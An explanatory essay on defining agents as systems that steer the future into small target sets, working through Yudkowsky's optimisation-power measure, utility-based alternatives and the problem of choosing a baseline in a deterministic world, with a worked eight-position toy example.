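# Agents as systems that steer the future: optimisation-based definitions of agency and the problem of steering in a deterministic world

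## What it means to say that agents steer the future

In the everyday sense, an agent is something that acts to achieve a goal, such as a person driving to the airport, a wolf hunting a deer, or perhaps a company or a chess program. Most accounts of agency explain such action by what the agent wants and what it believes about how to get it. Another approach sets wants and beliefs aside, at least at first, and defines an agent by its effects, as a physical system that pushes the world into a narrow set of the many states it might have been in. One can then recognise an agent by that effect, whatever it is made of and whatever goes on inside it.

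The idea of agents as systems that steer the future belongs mainly to agent foundations, a field that looks for a mathematical account of what agents are. People in the field usually call this steering "optimisation". *Optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, defines it as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space. It also says that researchers agree the concept is important but disagree about exactly what it is.

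The word "steer" is part of the problem, because we suppose that a driver who steers left could have gone right. But if the laws of nature and the present state of the world together determine everything that happens next, the car was always going to go left, and it is hard to say what the steering changed.

### States, trajectories and bits

The basic vocabulary comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A system's state space is the set of all configurations it could be in. A light switch has two, up and down, while a chessboard has one for every arrangement of the pieces. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) describes a dynamical system as a state space and a rule that takes each state to the next. A system's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through. If a coin on a table turns over once a minute, its trajectory is heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on.

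A system is deterministic when its complete present state fixes every later state. The coin is one such system. If it shows heads now, it will show heads again in a hundred minutes. A photograph of moving billiard balls does not fix where they will be a second later, because it is an incomplete state that leaves out their speeds and directions. If those are added, the idealised physics of the billiard table allows only one future.

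Some systems have an attractor, a state or set of states that many different trajectories enter and then stay in. The standard example is a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. The slopes form the basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system reaches the attractor. Every such basin has an edge. In the valley, the edge is the ridge, and a ball on the far side of it rolls somewhere else.

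Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a set of possibilities is. If a switch is equally likely to be up or down, its entropy is one bit, because one yes-or-no answer is enough to determine its position. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of three bits, because three such answers can single out one of them. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the entropy is the probability-weighted average of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of each possibility. Entropy in this sense is a property of a distribution over states, so a ball definitely at the bottom of a valley has zero entropy, as does a ball definitely halfway up.

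### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow wrote up the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a short essay that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

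In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, without reference to its internal structure. They call behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful when one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully. A clock does not, because its hands move towards no final condition, even though they move in an orderly way and people build clocks for a purpose. Nor does a gun, since it can fire at random.

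The torpedo has negative feedback, meaning that the gap at each moment between where it is heading and where the target is controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and his co-authors reserve the old word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. They also describe how it can break down. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger correcting signal, overshoot further on the other side, and swing ever more widely until it misses the light. They see the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, who show no obvious disturbance at rest but whose hand swings more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The comparison supports their larger claim that the same analysis of behaviour applies to machines and living things.

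The essay classes a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the eye to correct it. Yet it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The authors admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and that their definition of purpose is "operationally largely meaningless" as it stands. Their narrower idea of control by error is more precise.

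Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought teleology had fallen into disrepute chiefly because earlier writers took it to imply a cause that comes after its effect. A homing torpedo steers by correcting its present error in course, and the target's later destruction plays no part in the mechanism. A system can therefore be both purposeful, in their sense, and fully deterministic. But this does not explain what difference the purposeful behaviour makes when the torpedo's path was the only one open to it.

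### Small targets in a large space

In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) starts from the result rather than from a mechanism such as feedback. His example is a Toyota Corolla, made of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would make a car. Even shuffling just the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave a car whose air conditioner does not work. If all the arrangements were ranked by how well they suit a human driver, the Corolla would be in a tiny region near the top. It is not the best possible car, but something had to hit a very small target to produce it.

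Yudkowsky calls such a ranking a preference ordering, and he calls anything that produces outcomes high in one an optimisation process. If he thinks someone is a powerful intelligence and knows something about their preferences, he expects them to "steer reality into regions that are higher in your preference ordering". He proposes to measure the strength of this steering, or optimisation power, by how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would be under some baseline. The improbability depends on the baseline chosen. A working car is extremely unlikely to result from arranging atoms at random, but it is what we expect a car factory to produce.

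Steering the future does not require a mind. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky treats human intelligence and natural selection as two special cases of optimisation. Natural selection has no foresight, but it also produces structures that a random draw would almost never produce, and the ranking implicit in its results is by how efficiently things replicate.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) also applies the idea to prediction. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict with confidence that the car will arrive, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in a different district. Ordinarily, predicting an outcome requires following the steps that lead to it. To forecast where billiard balls will come to rest after a shot, for example, one has to follow their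 collisions.

One reader objected in the comments that a pinball's path is also very hard to calculate, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that makes gravity a genius. Another replied that the odds at each bumper are all there is to know about the pinball, whereas we could not infer from the odds of each move by the chess champion Garry Kasparov that he will win, unless we also knew that he was trying to. This is not quite right, because a complete table of his odds in every position, with a similar table for his opponent, would determine his chance of winning. A better reply is that nobody has such a table, and that knowing his goal, which takes only a few words to state, lets us predict much of what we could calculate from one.

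Another commenter saw no mystery, because control systems ordinarily behave this way. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. On this view, the airport drive is an example of the feedback that Rosenblueth and his co-authors described in 1943.

### The eight-position world

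A much smaller example makes the difficulties easier to see. A token sits on a track with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, next to a device with a switch. Time passes in ticks. While the device is on, it moves the token one position per tick towards position 3 and leaves it there once it arrives. While the device is off, the token stays put. The complete state consists of the token's position and the switch setting, so there are sixteen states, and the rule is deterministic.

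Suppose the token is equally likely to start at any of the eight positions. It reaches position 3 in three ticks from position 0 and in four ticks from position 7, which is the longest it takes from any position.

| Ticks elapsed | Possible positions, device on | Entropy, device on | Possible positions, device off | Entropy, device off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 7 | 3.00 bits | 0 to 7 | 3 bits |
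| 1 | 1 to 6 | 2.41 bits | 0 to 7 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 1.55 bits | 0 to 7 | 3 bits |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 0.54 bits | 0 to 7 | 3 bits |
| 4 | 3 only | 0 bits | 0 to 7 | 3 bits |

With the device on, position 3 is an attractor and the whole track is its basin, so the token ends up there wherever it starts. The device reduces the token's eight possible futures to one, whereas all eight remain when it is off. If anything steers, this device does, but almost every part of that claim needs clarifying.

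A measure of steering ought to reflect how narrow the target is relative to the number of possible positions. Here the target is one position in eight. A device that let the token rest anywhere from 2 to 4 would steer less tightly, and one that brought it to a single position on a track of a thousand would steer more tightly.

Whether an outcome is narrow depends on what it is compared with. If the token starts at 6 with the device on, it moves to 5, then 4, then 3, and given that start and that rule it could not have gone anywhere else. Altair notes that in some sense an outcome that did occur had probability 1, in which case the process did not push against any improbability. To find steering, we have to compare the actual trajectory with what happens from other starting positions, with what happens from the same start with the device off, or with a position drawn at random. These comparisons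 can give different results. If the token starts at 3, the device makes no difference compared with being switched off, but a token at position 3 is still a one-in-eight result compared with a random draw.

Unlike the original device, one that only plays back a fixed list of three steps to the left cannot correct for a disturbance. From position 6, both devices move the token along the same path and stop it at 3. But if someone moves the token from 4 back to 7 just before the last step, the original device still brings it to 3, while the playback device takes its one remaining step and leaves it at 6. The undisturbed trajectories are identical, so the difference between the devices shows only in what would have happened under other conditions.

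Position 3 may be a goal of whoever built the device, but the device itself has no stake in it. An observer can also read goals into anything. With the device off, one could say that the token's goal is to stay where it is, and the idle track would achieve this every time. *Defining optimization*, a companion to Dovetail's page, lists this among the hard cases for any definition, because one can always claim that a system was aiming at exactly the outcome it produced. The page does not treat the problem as serious, but it expects a good definition to deal with it.

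Finally, the table above does not identify which part of this world is the agent, because it would be exactly the same for two different kinds of device. If the device is a motor with a sensor, it is natural to call the two together the agent and treat the token as the thing they act on. If the device instead tilts the two halves of the track so that the token slides down to position 3, one position per tick, then no part obviously does the steering, except perhaps the slope, gravity or the person at the switch.

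### Optimisation without agency

Most writers who use these ideas hold that every agent optimises, but that some optimising systems are not agents. Altair gives two examples from an imaginary planet. Space probes land all over it and roll to the bottoms of its craters, and a rocket carries samples from its surface back to Earth. Both systems move towards a small set of states. But a probe reaches the bottom of a crater almost regardless of what is inside it, whereas a rocket with its parts in the wrong arrangement never leaves the ground. When a reader suspected that a solar flare would also count as an optimisation process, Altair agreed that it probably would. He regards agents as one type of optimiser and wants to understand optimisers in general first.

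Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, takes a similar view of what he calls optimizing systems, which keep moving towards a small target set from many starting states even when disturbed. A tree is an optimizing system because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch, but Flint does not count it as a goal-directed agent. He does count a robot whose goal is to move a ball to a certain spot. Dovetail draws the distinction by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about the change, while a ball rolling into a valley is not. This fits ordinary usage, but Dovetail itself puts "trying" in quotation marks, and the word brings back the mental vocabulary that the approach was meant to avoid.

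Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, distinguish agents from other systems by what they would do if their actions had different effects. A rock of just the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They therefore count the firm as an agent but not the rock, which fits the pipe by accident. They also note that Flint's proposal does not specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment.

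Some writers define optimisation more narrowly. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a coin that always lands heads and sees no need to say that the coin wants to, because "the coin always comes up heads" is just as informative. By that standard, calling something an optimiser is justified only if it helps predict something that a plain mechanical description does not, and a marble in a bowl would probably not qualify. *Defining optimization*, by contrast, accepts attractors as optimisers, though boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class.

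The other half of the common view, that every agent optimises, also needs care. A driver who gets stuck in traffic and misses the flight is still an agent, despite not having brought the world into the target set. The claim therefore has to concern what the driver tends to achieve over a range of circumstances, rather than a single outcome. The size of the target does not distinguish agents from other systems either. A steep crater may bring every probe to rest within a metre of the same point, while the rocket could come down anywhere in an ocean and still have done its job.

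## Measuring how small a target was hit

To calculate optimisation power, one needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure how large a set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can count them. *Measuring Optimization Power* takes the outcome the system reached, counts every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divides by the number of possible outcomes. If the result is one in a million, a random draw would do at least as well only once in a million tries on average.

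Yudkowsky then converts this fraction to bits, because optimisation tends to produce extremely small fractions. If *N* is the number of possible outcomes and *N*(*x*) is the number that rank at least as high as outcome *x*, then the optimisation power of reaching *x* is

OP(*x*) = log₂(*N* / *N*(*x*))

Each additional bit means that the target is half the size.

In the eight-position world, suppose we rank positions by how close they are to 3. No other position ranks as high as 3, so a token that reaches it scores log₂(8/1), or 3 bits. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all rank at least as high as 4, so reaching 4 scores log₂(8/3), or about 1.4 bits. Reaching position 7 scores zero, because all eight positions rank at least as high. If there were two separate tracks and both tokens ended on 3, that outcome would be one of 64 combinations and score 6 bits, the sum of the two separate scores.

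A token that starts on 3 and never moves also scores 3 bits, whether the device is on or off. The formula depends only on where the token ends up, so an outcome that something caused gets the same score as one that was already there. We could subtract the score of the starting position. The idle token would then score 0, and a token that moved from 7 to 3 would score 3 bits. But a device that held the token on 3 all day while someone kept trying to push it off would also score 0.

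### From counting to probability

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. The general version uses a baseline distribution *p*, and the choice of baseline raises problems of its own. Let *P*(*x*) be the total baseline probability of all outcomes at least as good as *x*. Then

OP(*x*) = log₂(1 / *P*(*x*))

*P*(*x*) is a sum for discrete outcomes and an integral for continuous ones. Suppose the token could stop anywhere on a strip eight units long, with the target in the middle and every point equally likely. If it stops half a unit from the target, the points at least as close form a stretch one unit long, an eighth of the strip, so it scores 3 bits. Halving the distance adds one bit. An exact hit scores infinity, since a single point has probability zero.

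An action may also have an uncertain result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the power of an action *a* as the average score of the outcomes it might lead to:

OP(*a*) = Σ *p*ₐ(*x*) OP(*x*)

Here *p*ₐ(*x*) is the probability that the action leads to *x*, and an integral replaces the sum in the continuous case. If the token starts at a random position, switching the device on for four ticks scores 3 bits. Leaving it off scores about 0.95 bits on average, even though nothing has happened, because lucky starting positions raise the average and no outcome can score below zero to offset them.

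### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes and a system achieves the second best. It scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.6 bits, whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests the system should score higher in the first case.

The omission matters more when results are uncertain. One device might always leave the token on 4, while another leaves it on 3 half the time and on 7 the other half. We cannot tell from the ranking alone which does better, because that depends on how much worse 7 is than 4. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* makes this point about agents in general. It adds that a baseline distribution would settle such comparisons by giving every outcome a score in bits, which one can average. But the bits reflect how rare an outcome is, which may have little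 to do with how good it is. The first device averages 1.4 bits and the second 1.5, although the second leaves the token twice as far from position 3 on average.

*Order-theoretic optimization*, another Dovetail page, acknowledges that an ordering can show whether a trajectory is going up but usually not whether one trajectory is optimising more strongly than another. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair argues that an ordering is enough, because optimisation is only movement up an ordering. He thinks agents need utilities, in order to choose between uncertain prospects, but optimisation does not. This view is defensible for single deterministic trajectories, which are what he studies. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues, however, that most real environments are unpredictable to us, so in practice we end up assigning values to outcomes anyway.

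### Utilities have no fixed zero or scale

A utility function, which gives each outcome a number, is the obvious way to include how much better one outcome is than another. The standard justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, the theorem shows that some utility function describes them, meaning that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. But if *u* describes the agent's choices, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*.

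Utility scales, like temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and unit. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, since the ratio is different in Fahrenheit, but if one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. For utilities, too, only ratios of differences are meaningful. If a measure of optimisation changes when we double every utility or add ten to each, it depends partly on our choice of scale.

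*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to solve this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome, *w*. In place of the share of baseline probability that lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, it takes their share of the baseline's expected utility above that minimum:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ [ Σ over *x*′ at least as good as *x* of *p*(*x*′)(*u*(*x*′) − *u*(*w*)) / Σ over all *x*′ of *p*(*x*′)(*u*(*x*′) − *u*(*w*)) ]

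The subtraction removes *b* and the division removes *a*. In the eight-position world, let the utility of a position be minus its distance from 3. Position 7 then has the lowest utility, −4. Subtracting this minimum from each position's utility gives values that add up to 16, of which position 3 contributes 4. Reaching position 3 therefore scores log₂(16/4), or 2 bits.

Now suppose we add an outcome that cannot happen whether the device is on or off: the track burns down, with a utility of −1000. Adding this outcome changes the scores, even though it should make no difference to them.

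| Final position | Ranking only | Utility above the worst outcome | The same, with the impossible fire added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 bits | 2.0 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 2 or 4 | 1.4 bits | 0.7 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 1 or 5 | 0.7 bits | 0.2 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 0 or 6 | 0.2 bits | 0 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 7 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Compared with the fire, every position is about equally good, so the utilities cancel and leave only the baseline probabilities. As the table shows, the scores return to those of the original measure and no longer reflect how much better one position is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* mistakenly claims that a sufficiently terrible impossible outcome makes the score arbitrarily low, because nearly all the baseline's utility then comes from avoiding a disaster that could never happen. The proposal still fails, since an impossible event should not affect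 the result.

One reader suggested replacing bits with either the number of standard deviations the achieved utility lies above the baseline average, or a linear scale on which the baseline average is 0 and the best possible outcome is 1. In the example, reaching 3 would score about 1.6 standard deviations, or 1 on the linear scale, and reaching 4 would score half as much on either measure. An impossible fire would not change either score.

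### What the impossibility result rules out

In a follow-up in 2023, the same writers asked whether any formula could do everything they wanted. They considered measures that depend on the baseline, on the distribution of results that an action produces and on a utility function, and they set six conditions:

1. The score changes continuously with all three.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
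3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. The score is zero whenever the action leaves expected utility at its baseline value.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If an action's results are a probabilistic mixture of two others, its score is the same mixture of their scores.

They proved that the only measures that meet all six conditions are expected utility with some choice of zero and unit. Condition 6 requires the score to be the average of some number attached to each outcome. Condition 5 requires these numbers to order all gambles exactly as the utilities do, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they can differ from the utilities only in zero and unit. Condition 4 then sets the baseline average to zero. Both of the reader's suggestions are measures of this kind.

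So the six conditions do not contradict one another. The impossibility arises only when an informal seventh is added, that the measure should be interesting, meaning it leads to insights that are hard to reach from utilities directly. The paper presents the theorem only as evidence against finding such a measure, because a cleverly chosen unit might still prove useful.

Yudkowsky's measure fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. It fails condition 1 because, if a slightly worse outcome gradually improves until it ties with the one achieved, the target set gains an outcome and the score suddenly drops. It fails condition 4 because it gives the idle device 0.95 bits. It fails condition 5 if utility is minus distance, because the device that gambles on 3 and 7 then has the lower expected utility but the higher score.

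Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, suggested dropping condition 6. His measure is the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would raise expected utility at least as much as the action did, so an action that doesn't raise expected utility scores zero. The follow-up measures the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence depends on which distribution comes first. A device that always brings the token to 3 scores infinity in the order the follow-up uses and 3 bits in the other.

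One could also question conditions 4 and 5. A reader imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, condition 5 gives it the higher score, although the robbery may be much harder. One of the writers agreed that a measure based on difficulty would be reasonable, but added that we may want to count only useful optimisation.

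### Utility as description length

johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, gets from utilities to bits by way of codes. An efficient code uses short strings for common things, as Morse code does with its single dot for "e". If a model gives an outcome probability *q*, the best code for that model uses log₂(1/*q*) bits to describe it. So we can turn preferences into a model by pretending that better outcomes are more probable:

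*q*(*x*) = 2^(α*u*(*x*)) / *Z*

Here α is any positive number, and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of *x* is then log₂ *Z* − α*u*(*x*) bits long. Since log₂ *Z* is the same for every outcome, an action that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected description length.

With utility equal to minus distance and α set to 1, it takes about 1.5 bits to describe a token on 3 and 5.5 bits to describe a token on 7, so moving it from 7 to 3 saves 4 bits. With α set to 2, the same move saves 8 bits, and the agent's preferences don't determine which value to use. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the number of bits saved is exactly the gain in expected utility, with the same arbitrary scale. It therefore doesn't give an absolute amount of optimisation.

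Its value is mainly as an interpretation. The expected description length is the entropy of the actual outcomes plus the divergence between their distribution and the model. johnswentworth concludes that one can see any expected-utility maximiser as trying to make the world look like a particular model. This holds only if the entropy is fixed. If it can fall, the best policy is to put the token on 3 every time, whereas the model with α equal to 1 gives that outcome a probability of only 36%. The post therefore adds variables to the description to keep the total entropy constant. Several readers noted that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already developed a closely related idea.

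### High scores in easy environments

In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader objected that Yudkowsky's measure can give very different scores to equally easy actions. Pressing a button that produces the best possible world gets an enormous score, while pressing a button next to it that produces a taco gets a much smaller one. A taco is also easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the score may measure the surroundings more than the agent.

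Yudkowsky had already described a way to score plans instead of outcomes. If we know what each plan would lead to and have a utility function, we can score the chosen plan by how unlikely a randomly selected plan would be to do at least as well. With only two buttons to choose from, pressing the better one scores 1 bit, however wonderful the result. If the good world required one particular sequence of a hundred presses, the score would be 100 bits. This answers the example, but it requires a list of the available plans and a measure over them. Also, a plan that is one in a trillion may still be obvious.

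*Measuring Optimization Power* does not claim to measure effort. A reader suggested that finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single hill. Yudkowsky replied that he was only measuring the size of a set, and that what is hard for one kind of search may be trivial for another. The post also separates optimisation power from how impressive a solution looks to us. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had to write the program only once, but the machine had to find good moves afresh in every game.

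A similar dispute arose over description length. One commenter imagined a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes, and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row and filling the bottom row are equally specific targets, about 44 bits each if the rocks are interchangeable, but filling the top row takes far more work. johnswentworth answered that the energy matters because we could have used it elsewhere, so the difference would appear if we included the rest of the world. The commenter was not convinced, because the same energy might turn one huge die to a chosen face or a thousand small ones, which would narrow the possibilities by about 2.6 bits and 2,585 bits respectively. The commenter seems right that the size of a target and the effort needed to hit it are separate quantities, so if we want to know how hard something was, we have to measure the effort as well.

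### Targets chosen after the fact

All these calculations take the ranking as given. But if the device is off and the token sits on 6, we can still get a score of 3 bits by choosing afterwards to rank positions by closeness to 6. *Defining optimization* compares choosing the ranking this way to the argument that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function.

Yudkowsky's answer is to count the length of the target's description against the bits of optimisation. Suppose 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence, and we claim that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. The claim earns 30 bits, but specifying the sequence also takes 30 bits, so the net gain is zero. Supposing a goal is worthwhile only if the goal, together with how powerfully something pursues it, shortens our total description of what we observe. A later measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is also based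 on how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour.

In the eight-position world, naming one position takes 3 bits and a single arrival there scores 3 bits, so one run gives no reason to believe in the target. But if we start the token at random ten times with the device on, and it ends on position 3 every time, the arrivals score 30 bits in total and naming the target still takes only 3. With the device off, the final positions vary, and we would have to name a new target for almost every run.

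The idle token's supposed goal of staying where it is passes this test, because the description is short and fits all ten runs. But it fails Yudkowsky's requirement that describing something by its goals must improve on a plain mechanical description, here "the token does not move". However, "the token moves one step per tick towards 3" is just as good a description of the working device, so that device would not count as an optimiser either. Yudkowsky accepts that whether something meets the requirement depends on what the observer knows, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human mechanically too.

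A high score can also be weak evidence of an optimiser. Yudkowsky treats the score as how surprised we would be by the outcome if there were no optimiser, but a reader pointed out that we also need to know how likely the outcome would be if there were one. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of only 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of scoring that high without one is 1 in 1,024.

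## Choosing the comparison when only one future is possible

Optimisation power compares what happened with a baseline, and the baseline has to leave room for something else to have happened. A deterministic world does not seem to leave any. If *s* is its complete present state and *f* is the rule that takes each state to the next, the state after *t* ticks is whatever results from applying *f* to *s* exactly *t* times. For anyone who knows both, the probability of an outcome at least as good as *x* is therefore

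*P*(*x*) = 1 if that later state ranks at least as high as *x*, and 0 if it does not

Putting these two values into log₂(1/*P*(*x*)) gives 0 bits and infinity. No other score is possible.

In the eight-position world, suppose the device is on and brings the token to 3, and let the baseline be what would have happened with the device off. The same device then gets a different score depending on what we know about where the token started. If we know the token started at 0, it would have stayed there, so reaching 3 has probability 0 under the baseline and the score is infinite. If we know it started at 3, it would have been there anyway, so the score is 0. If we treat all eight starts as equally likely, the baseline probability is 1/8 and the score is 3 bits.

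We get the 3 bits by mixing the eight starts into one distribution and then taking the logarithm. Scoring each start separately and averaging the results would give infinity, because seven of the starts score infinity. The finite score therefore comes entirely from the spread of starts.

Some of the trouble comes from measuring in bits. We could instead count how many positions closer to 3 the token ends up than it would have with the device off. The count is three if the token starts at 0 and zero if it starts at 3. This measure needs no probabilities, but its unit is arbitrary, as on any utility scale, and it still compares the actual world with one in which the device is off. So every measure of this kind needs a comparison, and a measure in bits also needs some uncertainty within the comparison.

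### The candidate baselines

The table shows what several baselines give when the device is on and the token is on position 3 after four ticks.

| Baseline | Score if the start was 0 | Score if the start was 3 | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions equally likely | 3 bits | 3 bits | The list of states and their weights |
| Beliefs of an observer who knows the start and assumes the device is off | Infinite | 0 bits | The observer |
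| Device off, all starts equally likely | 3 bits | 3 bits | The spread of starts |
| Device removed, idle or switched off, same start | Infinite | 0 bits | What to change, and what to put in its place |
| Device replaced by one that moves the token towards a random position | 3 bits | 3 bits | The possible replacements and their odds |
| Device replaced by one that moves the token left or right on a coin flip | 4 bits | 1.4 bits | The same |

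A uniform measure over states needs only a list of the states, but the score depends heavily on that list. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list consisting of "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and a vast number of ways of breaking them. Anything that kept the laws going would then look like a superb optimiser. If we add 992 positions that the token can never reach, its arrival at position 3 scores about 10 bits instead of 3 bits. If we recognise only two outcomes, "on 3" and "not on 3", it scores 1 bit.

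Physics has a less arbitrary way to weigh states. Ismael's *The Open Universe* describes the one used in statistical mechanics, where an exact state is the position and momentum of every particle. Given a coarse description of a system, the probability that its exact state lies in some region is proportional to the region's volume. Ismael notes that this postulate does not follow from the laws of motion. Physicists use it because it matches observed statistics. It is probably the best case for a uniform measure, but it applies only once we have chosen a coarse description.

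If the baseline is instead an observer's ignorance, two people can give the same event different scores. Someone who saw the token start at position 3 would give its presence there 0 bits, while someone who looked away would give it 3 bits.

A spread of initial conditions need not represent anyone's ignorance. Suppose a machine puts a token on each of the eight positions in turn. With the device off, one in eight of the tokens would end on 3, whoever counts them. The baseline is then a fact about a batch of runs, but it depends on which runs are in the batch. If the machine used only positions 2, 3 and 4, the score would fall to about 1.6 bits. The universe as a whole has had only one run, so there is no such batch for it.

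Perhaps the most natural comparison is with the same world without the candidate agent. One of the writers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the chance of finding the room tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048, the robot's work scores 11 bits. The writer adds that we have to avoid probabilities of zero, as is standard practice in Bayesian statistics. But someone with complete knowledge of the room could not avoid them.

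Removal also gives odd answers about what caused an outcome. If a flatmate would have tidied the room in the robot's absence, the robot scores almost nothing, even though it did all the tidying. A bottle cap scores well, because the water would run out without it. We also have to know what to take away. We can unplug a motor, but if the device consists of two slopes, removing it might leave a flat track or no track at all.

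A null-action baseline leaves the agent in place and compares the outcome of what it did with the outcome of doing nothing. A reader defended this baseline on the grounds that turning $1,000 into $1,000,000 deserves more credit than having $1,000,000 and sitting still. The baseline works well when there is an obvious way to do nothing. But for a driver on a bend, doing nothing could mean letting go of the wheel or holding it still, and these would take the car to different places.

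Randomising part of the system has the advantage that the score can be finite even if we know everything about the actual world, because the comparison supplies its own randomness. But the score depends on how we randomise. As the table shows, a random destination and a random series of steps give different scores for the same arrival. The test also counts too many things as steering. If we replaced a car's fuel line with a random arrangement of the same atoms, the car would not reach the airport, so the fuel line passes the test as easily as the driver.

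Finally, we could intervene on the switch and leave everything else alone. Suppose the device has moved the token from 6 to 4, and we ask what would happen if the switch were now off. The rule of this world never changes the switch. We can keep the rule, in which case the switch must always have been off and the token must have started at 4, or we can keep the past and let the rule fail once, at the switch. The best-known accounts of such "what if" questions, by the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, broadly keep the past and allow a local break in the laws. Either way the token stays on 4 from now on, so the choice makes no difference here to questions about the future. An intervention does not depend on anybody's beliefs, but from one exact start it still leads to one outcome, so a score in bits is again either 0 or infinite.

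The same writer suggested that anyone who dislikes talk of imaginary worlds could run a controlled experiment. They would set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot in it, then set up the room the same way again and record what happens without the robot. Nobody can put every atom back, so "the same way" has to mean the same under a coarse description. The room might then sometimes end up tidy without the robot, and many repetitions would give a frequency between 0 and 1. This is the most convincing of the proposals, though it measures what robots do in rooms of a certain kind rather than what one robot did on one occasion.

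### Whether beliefs can measure a physical fact

Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to any measure that depends on a prior, because it seems to imply that the more we know about how an agent works, the less optimised its results are. Under such a measure, an optimisation algorithm would not count as one for the programmer who wrote it and so knows where it will end up.

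Altair replied that Yudkowsky's measure is a direct application of Bayes' theorem. We can work out how surprising the outcome would be without an optimiser even when we know there is one. Learning about the optimiser makes the outcome less surprising, but it does not make the system less of an optimiser. Baker was not persuaded, arguing that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer".

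That claim is too strong, because someone who knows everything about the eight-position world, including that the token would have stayed at 0 with the device off, should score the token's arrival at 3 as infinite, not zero. Complete knowledge does rule out every score between zero and infinity, which leaves no way to say that one device steers more than another.

Baker also offered a parody in which somebody defines an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, and locates atoms by replacing parts of the world with random noise until the hypothesis fails. It is hard to see how anyone could develop atomic theory that way. Altair answered that Yudkowsky's formula was only a measure of optimisation and did not define it, just as we can measure an object's length without defining an object as a thing that has length.

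Another commenter, aysja, thought the comparison with length failed because length is a property of the object itself, whereas optimisation power seems to be a property of our picture of the world. Thermodynamics has a similar puzzle. If entropy only measures our uncertainty, we seem to have to say that ice cubes melt because we become less certain of their state. aysja also argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Someone who knows that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley already knows much of what makes one task harder than another.

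The robot example was a reply to this objection. The 11 bits don't reflect uncertainty about the robot, and the score rises as we become more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy. But aysja's deeper worry was about the comparison itself. If the world can go only one way, and we know that the robot cleans the room, then the robot could not have left it dirty, and the world in which the room stays dirty exists only in our heads.

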